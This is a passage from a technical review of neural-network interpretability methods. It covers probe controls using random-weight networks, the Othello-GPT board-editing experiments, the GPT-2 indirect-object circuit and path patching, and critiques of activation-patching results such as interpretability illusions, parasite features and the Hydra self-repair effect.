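Besides full randomisation, the paper proposes four controls that test different things: re-randomising a single block of layers, using a partly trained checkpoint, rotating the activations at random and shuffling the labels. Shuffling the labels reveals whether a probe fits noise, but a probe on the random BERT could easily pass that test, since the activations do carry information about the true labels. A random rotation is a sensible control for claims about individual neurons, but it is useless for an unrestricted linear probe, which can undo the rotation.

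The paper applied the test to three tasks, with 100 random copies for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did clearly better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. However, the gap grew in later layers, and a test with 1,000 sentences could have missed a real difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

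The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia 160M. This time the control kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and after the random layers the figure was still 38%. The trained model's final layers did better than that by about 25 standard deviations. So training the layers above the embeddings improved the predictions, but much of the information about location was already in the embeddings.

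### A random network still carries its input

One reply is that the dead salmon is a poor comparison, because it takes in nothing from a photograph, whereas a transformer with random weights receives the whole text and may lose very little of it. "Superb" and "feeble" still produce different activations after twelve random layers. A probe that learns to tell them apart has found real information, so it is correct to report that the sentiment is decodable.

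The revised paper largely accepts this. It warns that its part-of-speech result does not show that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is available from the embeddings and survives random layers. The control measures how much the trained model's result exceeds the random one's. Heap and colleagues likewise allow that a random network performs a simple computation, such as preserving sparse structure in its input, which an autoencoder might describe faithfully. It is a mistake to attribute to training, or to an algorithm inside the model, something that was already in the text.

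A probe can also be useful without explaining anything. Someone who wants to flag hostile reviews needs a classifier that works on new reviews, and it doesn't matter to her whether layer 12 uses the sentiment. To judge the probe, she would compare it with a classifier that reads the text directly. The Dead Salmons paper agrees that usefulness is a legitimate standard, but adds that usefulness benchmarks can also mislead if they lack a control or an estimate of uncertainty.

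A probe's score counts towards an explanation only to the extent that it exceeds the scores on the controls. Suppose a sentiment probe scores 92% on layer 12, 80% on the same layer in copies of the network with random weights, and 83% on the embeddings. If the differences exceed the variation between runs, they support the claim that training made sentiment easier to read linearly at layer 12, by about 12 points over random weights and 9 over the embeddings. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a finer comparison. It gives the probe the embeddings and the layer together and measures how much better the probe does than with the embeddings alone, which shows whether the layer makes anything available that the embeddings did not.

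None of these comparisons involves the layers above 12, so they can't show that Harding's use criterion is met. They do identify a direction $w$ worth changing to test whether the network uses it. Researchers who had trained probes to read the board from a network that predicts Othello moves then altered the activations to see whether the predicted moves changed.

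## Intervention studies: changing activations and observing the output

To find out whether a network uses the information that a probe reads, researchers change some of the activations, let the rest of the network run as usual, and measure the effect on the output. Two studies from 2022 used this method from different starting points. In the Othello study, researchers trained a probe and then edited the activations it read. Researchers studying GPT-2 started with the model's answer and worked backwards to the components that produced it.

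### A board game learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out which moves are legal from a list of past moves requires working out the current board.

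In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal Othello games. Each game was a list of moves, with an arbitrary word for each of the 60 playable squares. The training data contained no board, colours or rules. After training, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising whole games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move.

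The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. The best linear probe had an error rate of 20.4%, not much lower than the 26.7% achieved by the best linear probe on a network with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer reached 1.7%, while probes of the same kind on the random network had error rates of at least 25.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

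Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels were the problem. They asked their linear probes whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and accuracy rose to 99.6%. Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $s$ be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of a disc, with +1 for black, is then

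$$c = m \cdot s .$$

If the network stores $m$ and $s$ along two directions, no weighted sum of them gives the product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour, though it can still identify empty squares. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and the colour of the others at chance would be correct about $53 + 47/2 \approx 76\%$ of the time. Nanda and colleagues' linear colour probes had an accuracy of about 75% in most layers. Probes on the random network are fairly accurate for a similar reason, because whether a square is occupied depends only on whether it appears in the list of moves, and random layers preserve much of that information.

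Nanda and colleagues' random control was weak because it scored about 35%, below the 62% from always guessing the most common state of each square. Li and colleagues got roughly 73% accuracy from a random network, which is a more demanding comparison, and the trained network's 99.6% is still far above it.

### Editing the board

A probe that reads the board also suggests how to change it. Suppose $x$ is a list of activations, $p(x)$ is the probe's estimate of the board, and $B'$ is the same board with one square changed. Li and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed and repeatedly adjusted the activations by

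$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $L$ measures how far the estimate is from $B'$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. They made this edit at the most recent move in five successive layers, from the fourth to the last. Editing one layer wasn't enough, since later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. In one example, the probe showed an edited disc back in its original colour one layer later.

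If $N$ moves are legal on the edited board, the network should now rank those $N$ moves highest. The researchers counted the illegal moves among its top $N$ and the legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on another 1,000 that it cannot. Each illegal move in the top $N$ displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that an average of 0.12 is about one illegal move for every 17 boards.

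The linear probe allowed a simpler edit. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations in each layer, which reduced errors from 2.72 without an edit to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

These results are convincing partly because the probes were trained only on board positions, not on the network's move predictions. By contrast, distributed alignment search fits its rotation to the network's output, so it could partly create the effect it measures. The unreachable boards also make it hard to argue that the network just looks up moves for sequences it has seen, because no legal sequence of moves leads to those boards.

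The edits therefore show that, on boards like the ones tested, changing one square along these directions in these layers changes the network's predicted moves in the way the rules of Othello require. The experiment with unreachable boards extends this claim to a wider range of boards, but not to edits of many squares at once or to edits in a single layer, which Nanda and colleagues found less effective. It also doesn't show whether the network uses its internal representation of the board every time it predicts a move.

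### How far the board model extends

Nanda and colleagues found a reason to doubt that the network works out the legal moves from the board. If it does, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. They compared the first layer where the probe got all 64 squares right with the first layer where the network's output step, applied early, ranked the legal moves correctly. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The result was similar when they required the probe to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

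Even so, edits to the board continued to work in the second half of the game, where they reduced the errors from 1.988 to 0.112. One explanation is that the network also has a shortcut. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are likely to be legal moves, so a rough rule about empty squares and their neighbours might be enough to predict them. Another explanation is that early layers make a rough prediction and later layers use the board to refine it. The evidence about whether the board or the prediction came first comes from decoding, so the shortcut remains a hypothesis. But the end-game results illustrate how an edit can reliably control an output that the network can also produce another way.

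*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the finding to other architectures. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned similar features of the board. Matching these features to the board without labelled examples was up to 99% accurate. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided. It is stronger evidence that such models generally learn the board layout. But unlike the edits to Othello-GPT, the matching doesn't test whether each model uses the layout to choose moves.

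### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Whereas the Othello researchers knew which information to look for, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, started with a behaviour and tried to find which parts of an ordinary language model produce it and what each part does. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on the indirect-object task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". This is the same task on which alignment maps later achieved perfect scores even with random Pythia models.

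Their main measure was the *logit difference*. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task and reported that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of its prompts right. That study presumably counted an answer as right only if the right name had a higher logit than every other word.

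At each position in a text, an attention head computes a *query* and compares it with a *key* from every position up to that point. It then copies a mixture of those positions' *values*, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of components that carries it out. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
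|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same by finding the word that followed the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 3 | Look back at the remaining name and copy it to the output |
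| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the usual name movers are missing |

Together, most of these groups find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The negative heads make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this stops the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

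### Path patching

Replacing a head's output with its value on another sentence also changes everything that later heads compute from it. The model's answer may change because the head affects it directly or because the head influences another head that does. Wang and colleagues developed *path patching* to measure these connections separately. It requires a sender (a head), a receiver (the model's output, or the queries, keys or values of some later heads), an original sentence, and a second sentence with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John.

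1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, but give the sender its value from the second sentence. Hold every other head at its original value, so that the change can't travel through other heads.
3. Record what the receiver would now get.
4. Run the model on the original sentence once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it run normally.
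5. Measure the change in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

When the receiver was the model's output, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect, and patching three of them sharply lowered the logit difference. Those heads attended mostly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers.

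They then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four earlier heads that influence these queries, called the S-inhibition heads. Patching these four heads made the name movers attend more to "John". Repeating the procedure led back to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and from those to the previous-token heads.

### Two signals with measurable effects

Path patching identifies which heads influence which, but not what information passes between them. Wang and colleagues suspected that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. They tested this by taking the four heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserting them into the original run. Replacing the names with random ones in the same positions keeps the position signal but removes the useful name signal. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first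 clause reverses the position signal and leaves the name signal unchanged. The table gives the resulting logit differences, where a negative number means the model gives "John" the higher logit.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum predicts these numbers quite well. If $p$ is +1 or −1 for the original or reversed position signal, and $t$ is +1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or reversed name signal, the logit difference is roughly

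$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t ,$$

with an average error of 7% of the original difference. So position matters more than twice as much as the name. This is closer to what Woodward's standard demands than finding that the heads matter, because it tells an experimenter how much the output will change under six different interventions. It also reveals what a simpler account leaves out. The one-variable algorithm that researchers later tested on Pythia, which records only the order of the names, has a place for the position signal but none for the name signal.

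### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested whether their circuit was enough to explain the behaviour. To remove a head, they replaced its output with the average of its output over sentences that use the same template but have three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but preserves the grammar. Below, $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $C \setminus K$ the circuit without the heads in a set $K$.

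**Faithfulness** requires the circuit $C$ to perform about as well as the model $M$, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. With all the other heads removed, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly after the same heads are removed from both, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms and gives the right answer if either of them works. A circuit with only one of the mechanisms is perfectly faithful, but if we remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, only the model still gives the right answer. Testing every set $K$ would take far too long, so the researchers tried random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets built one head at a time to make the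 gap as large as possible. The first two kinds of set produced only small gaps, but one of the third kind produced a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit failed the test.

**Minimality** requires that, for each head in the circuit, there is a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that removing the head after removing $K$ noticeably changes the circuit's performance. The researchers found such a set for every head, but the smallest changes were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

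The comparison with a simpler circuit shows why faithfulness alone isn't enough. The simpler circuit had about half the full circuit's heads and lacked the backup and negative name movers, among others. It differed from the model by only 0.1, which made it slightly more faithful than the full circuit. Tests that removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. But when the researchers searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps between circuit and model, the gaps were similarly large for both circuits.

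Surprisingly, when the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Path patching showed that the name movers normally supply most of the answer, but anyone who only removed them would have concluded that they hardly matter. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout during training may have taught the model to compensate for missing parts, but they leave the cause open.

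The explanation is also incomplete because it doesn't account for the MLPs, the layers between GPT-2's attention layers that process each position separately. The faithfulness test left all the MLPs in place, so the 87% doesn't measure how much the task depends on them. Removing a single MLP usually did little harm, but the model couldn't do the task when the researchers removed every MLP after the first. The circuit therefore depends on components whose role Wang and colleagues say they don't understand.

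Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on finding the name that occurs twice, repeating the other name should make it choose the wrong one more often. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, an added sentence says "Mary had a good day", and the text stops just before naming the person to whom John gives a bottle of milk. Both names then occur twice. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of such examples, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead of "Mary", the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the circuit behaves on them.

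### Causal and correlational features compared

If causal links capture how a model solves a task, they should help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs better than other correlates of success do. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from 2024. They tried to predict whether its answers would be correct on five tasks:

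- the indirect-object task;
- PriceTag, which asks whether an item's price lies between two limits;
- RAVEL, which asks for facts;
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects;
- UnlearnHP, which tests whether the model follows an instruction.

Researchers already had a good account of the algorithm for the first two tasks, but only a partial one for the others, such as the shared multiple-choice format of the MMLU questions.

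Both of the paper's prediction methods begin with distributed alignment search, which finds the coordinates that hold an important variable. In *counterfactual simulation*, the researchers take the variable's value from a new input and insert it into several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly. In the indirect-object task, the variable is whether the right name comes first or second. If the right name comes first in the new sentence, the model should now output the first name in each familiar sentence. The share of familiar sentences in which it does so is the predicted chance that the model answers the new input correctly. The method assumes that whether the value works in other contexts depends on whether the model computed it properly.

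*Value probing* takes less computation. It trains a classifier on familiar inputs to read the variable's value from its coordinates, then uses the classifier's confidence on the new input as the prediction. Low confidence suggests that the activations lie between two values or outside the usual range.

One baseline that doesn't require a causal account is the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer. Another is a probe trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness directly, usually from the activations at the last position of the prompt. The researchers also trained such probes on *background* activations, which lie outside the coordinates that hold the variable.

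They then changed each task in two ways that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as translating names or replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign. The table shows one change for each of four tasks, with the AUROC on familiar inputs first and on changed inputs second. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe at last position | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
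| PriceTag, different currency | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Indirect object, names in another language | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

The ordinary probe often matches or beats counterfactual simulation on familiar inputs, but it loses much of its accuracy on changed ones, presumably because it learned correlations that held only for the familiar inputs. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, with an average AUROC 13.84% higher than earlier baselines. One exception was UnlearnHP with longer prompts, where the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.931 and counterfactual simulation 0.860. Value probing was much less reliable, scoring only 0.611 when the names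 were in another language.

Counterfactual simulation has advantages over the baselines besides its choice of activations, since it uses a known algorithm and runs the model many times for each prediction. A fairer test of the activations themselves is to apply the same correctness probe in different places. Averaged over the ten changes, the probe scored 0.78 on the causal variables, 0.71 at the last position and 0.68 on the background activations. The causal variables therefore seem to predict correctness better, but their advantage is smaller than in the headline comparison and doesn't appear in every case. For rephrased indirect-object sentences, the probe scored 0.749 on background activations and 0.665 on the causal variable.

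Huang and colleagues also compared these predictions with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Alignments with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, until the IIA was close to 1. Some activations in early layers had very strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes those variables properly even when its final answer is wrong. For example, a model can represent both price limits and then make a mistake in the comparison. An intervention that changes the answer can therefore identify a real step in the computation without identifying the step that fails.

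### Different algorithms for different inputs

Most interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) scores are neither perfect nor close to chance. If 70% of swaps produce the output the algorithm predicts, the algorithm might describe the network correctly on most inputs and wrongly on the rest, or it might be a misleading account of all of them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addressed this by letting a candidate explanation use different algorithms for different inputs.

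Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and it learned to answer all 1,000 possible inputs correctly. The model might add the first two numbers and then the third, or start with a different pair. Using distributed alignment search, they found the three numbers stored separately up to layer 4 and only their total in layer 11. Between those layers, no account of which pair the model added first was fully accurate, although adding the first two numbers fitted best. They attribute this to the model reading from left to right. One account fitted perfectly in every layer, but only because its single variable was the final total. They call it the trivial model because it doesn't describe how the network computes that total.

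A *combined causal model* divides the inputs into groups and assigns an algorithm to each group. For example, a network that adds three numbers might start with the first two when the first number is small and with the last two when it is larger. Inputs that fit no informative algorithm go to the trivial model. The *strength* of the explanation is the share of inputs assigned to informative algorithms, and its faithfulness is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). These measures make the trade-off between strength and faithfulness explicit. Assigning every input to the trivial model, for instance, gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength.

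To form the groups, Pîslar and colleagues swapped each candidate variable between every pair of inputs, in both directions. For each algorithm, they then collected as many inputs as possible while keeping the average success of the swaps above a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest of these groups to its algorithm and repeated the process with the remaining inputs.

In a second task, the model evaluated 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". One candidate algorithm for layer 10 stores X itself, and another stores X after applying any "not" directly in front of it. Each explained at most half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness, but together they explained 75%, and another combination explained 88%. This may be because the layer is at different stages of the computation for different inputs. When the required IIA was only 0.8, each algorithm alone covered all the inputs,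 so the lower threshold hid the differences between inputs.

But more flexible explanations are easier to fit. The procedure uses the same swaps to choose the groups and to measure faithfulness, so a combination of algorithms will tend to cover more inputs even if the inputs in each group have nothing in common. A rule such as "the first number is at most 3" would predict which algorithm the network follows on an untested input, but a list of the inputs on which each algorithm worked would not.

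## Intervention studies: how a successful result can mislead

A successful intervention shows that some activations can control the output, but not that the network normally controls its output through them. Conversely, removing a component may barely change the output even though the network relies on that component. Most of the evidence for both problems comes from 2022–2024 and older models such as GPT-2, but a 2026 paper also found the first problem in Llama 3.1 8B.

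### A patch that activates a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the first problem with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units and the output are

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + h_3 ,$$

so the network just copies its input. Unit $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Unit $h_1$ also holds the input, but it is *disconnected*, because the output ignores it. Unit $h_2$ would affect the output, but it is *dormant*, because it is zero for every input.

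Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in activations from a run with input 5. Patching $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone changes nothing. But we can also patch along the diagonal between them, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, using

$$h' = h + \left(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h\right) v .$$

The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$. The activations go from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The diagonal appears to carry the input as well as $h_3$ does.

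If we plot $h_1$ horizontally and $h_2$ vertically, all real inputs lie on the horizontal axis. A patch along the diagonal can only move a point diagonally, so it moves the point off the axis, where no real input lies. Of these two units, only $h_1$ differs between the two inputs, but the patch affects the output only through $h_2$. Replacing both units completely instead gives $(5, 0, 1)$ and leaves the output at 1, which shows that the diagonal patch's result was misleading.

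Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for one direction that records whether the right name comes first or second. They searched the hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8 and also the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The earlier circuit study had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Its 3,072 hidden activations feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the rest of the model.

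| What the patch replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

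Changing the MLP's activations along a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name. This doesn't show that the MLP normally carries the names' positions. Replacing all of the MLP's activations, including those along that direction, slightly increased the preference for the right name. Most of the original effect also disappeared when the direction's disconnected part, which doesn't affect the MLP's output, was removed. The same controls made little difference to the result in the residual stream.

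Testing on new examples didn't expose the problem, even though the test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. A randomised control was more revealing. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could find a direction with an even stronger effect.

They expect such directions in most MLPs that sit between two communicating components. The MLP receives the signal, so some of its activations vary with it, and some combination of its activations can write to the direction that later components read. Both can be true even if the MLP does nothing with the signal. They recommend searching the residual stream instead, because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position must pass through it.

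### Does the direction count as an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group that developed DAS, objected to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the three-unit network. Its output depends only on the direction $(0, 2, 1)$, and the part of $h_3$ that lies along it is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so $h_3$ itself would count as an illusion. This figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the full 5, although they expect rescaling to make the result look worse. The misleading diagonal gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. Wu and colleagues'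 general point still holds, because in this network neither version of the test separates the good direction from the bad one.

Replacing whole groups of units does separate them, but only if we have already decided that $h_1$ and $h_2$ belong together and $h_3$ doesn't. A rotation of the hidden layer would swap their roles. In GPT-2 the architecture provides the grouping, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes components such as MLPs are meaningful units. They also acknowledge that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that a patch along one direction would separate them. They think this is unlikely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights.

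Wu and colleagues also dispute the size of the effect. They interpret 4.2% of answers flipped as a failure to find anything, and point out that the other measure, the fall in logit difference, can be high when behaviour doesn't change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model still prefers the same name. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share one signal, so a component that reliably halves the preference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' results support this argument. With the same method, the attention output of layer 8 as a whole reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 48%, but each individual head reached 0%, including two that the circuit study had credited with sending the position signal. A low score for one part is therefore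 weak evidence that the part does nothing.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts to change an answer, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and tested it on that same pair. Such a direction might correspond only to the algorithm "return the other prompt's answer" and would probably not work for other facts. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting one direction to many examples and testing it on new ones.

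The name experiment already met that requirement, and the case against the MLP doesn't depend only on the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues prefer to call such directions "discoveries about distributed representations". But if random weights allow an even stronger effect, the discovery can't be about what the MLP learned in training. The two sides are also closer than the titles suggest, since Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the criticism.

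### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases that don't need a disconnected direction, so the objection about ignored activations no longer applies. The first example is a nonsensical grammar rule under which "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent model follows this rule, but a model's activations do separate men from women along one direction, and moving the activations along another direction changes the verb from singular to plural. A *parasite feature* links two such directions, although the model doesn't use the first to control the second.

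An invertible linear map makes this link easy. Patching one coordinate under such a map always has the form

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \left(r\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\right) w ,$$

where $r$ is the direction the patch reads from, $w$ is the direction it writes to, and the only restriction is that $r \cdot w = 1$.

Suppose the activations are two numbers. The first is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the second is −1 for every singular subject. The model chooses a plural verb when the second number is above zero. If the patch reads along $r = (1, 0)$ and writes along $w = (1, 2)$, patching from a woman to a man turns $(-1, -1)$ into $(1, 3)$, and the model chooses "are". Patching from a man to a woman or to another man gives "is", as the nonsensical rule requires. The rule fails only for swaps between two women, where it requires "are" but the patch changes nothing and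 the model still chooses "is". A rotation can't produce "are" here because it has to read and write along the same direction of length 1. It can raise the second number by at most 1, to zero, and a plural verb requires a number above zero.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the two classes of inputs separate clearly enough along one direction, and another direction reliably steers the output, then a linear map can make swaps between the classes steer the output while swaps within a class leave it unchanged. Rotations can do the same under stricter conditions. Restricting the alignment map to linear functions therefore avoids the arbitrary lookup tables of the 2025 theorem but still allows false positives.

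The map used in these experiments was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates all the activations and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. In Pythia 1B, this was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb in held-out sentences. The map again did better than a rotation in Qwen2 1.5B, but in GPT-2 medium a plain rotation did about as well. At its best layer, that rotation multiplied the relative odds of the intended verb more than tenfold. Ordinary DAS, which uses a plain rotation, may therefore find parasites too.

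That rule is implausible, so they also tested a plausible hypothesis, that a model adding 27 and 64 stores whether the last digits produce a carry. If it does, replacing this value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but earlier work on a 2025 benchmark had failed to find the carry with a rotation. The more flexible map succeeded in layer 20, which seems to show that Llama stores a carry there in a form that rotations miss.

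In the best control, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each whole number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version worked in at least 96.6% of tests. No sensible method of addition adds 3 for a carry, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses a carry in this way.

They also removed the two coordinates altogether. Llama still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and 99.12% on average after removing random pairs of coordinates. The drop is more than twice the reported variation between random pairs (0.13 points), but far too small to suggest that addition depends on the two coordinates.

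Llama might still have a carry variable that it represents non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues note. Their definition of a parasite also requires the two directions to be causally independent, a condition they leave partly informal. Independence is easy to accept for gender and verb number, but a carry should affect the tens digit, so the addition example depends more on the controls.

Another example concerns reviews. In sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", a fitted direction let the topic (food or entertainment) control whether Llama called the sentiment positive or negative. On new words, it made the intended label about 37 times as likely relative to the other label. Swaps between two nouns of the same topic should have changed nothing, but they also had a clear effect. Reporting these swaps separately would have provided a warning.

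Checking whether patched activations look unusual may not reveal that a result is misleading. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from normal activations into harmless ones and pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. A parasite's steering direction can be active in ordinary text, for example whenever the subject really is plural. The patched activations may then look like those of a normal sentence, though not the one the model is reading.

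### When removing a component changes little

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the removal test for the carry. Other components may compensate for what is missing, as the backup heads in GPT-2 did when researchers removed the name movers.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance for the most probable next word in two ways.

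The first measure is the layer's *direct effect*, which is how much its own contribution to the residual stream adds to a word's score. This can be calculated because the residual stream is a sum, which the output step converts into a score for each word. For the second measure, the *total effect*, the researchers replaced a layer's output with its values on 15 other prompts, let later layers respond, and measured the change in the final score. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. The two measures were only weakly correlated except in late layers.

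In their detailed examples, one attention layer mattered a lot by the first measure. When the researchers ablated it (replaced its output in this way), a later attention layer contributed more; for instance, layer 20 partly made up for layer 18. Late MLPs normally lowered the score of the leading word, but they lowered it less after the ablation, which also helped to restore the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation, which was only partial on average, the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads.

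Their model was trained without dropout, so such backups can arise without it, although learning to cope with dropout remains a possible cause in GPT-2. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) provides further evidence that language models can compensate for missing components.

Removing part of a network can have a small effect for several reasons. Suppose two networks each have two paths, $A$ and $B$, that can each supply a score of 3 for the right answer, and the output is $y = \min(3, A + B)$. In the first network, both paths always supply 3. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, as when two stones hit a window together and either alone would have broken it. In the second network, $A$ supplies 3 and $B$ is a backup that supplies $3 - A$, which is normally 0.

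| Experiment | $y$ with two active paths | $y$ with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Remove $A$ | 3 | 3 |
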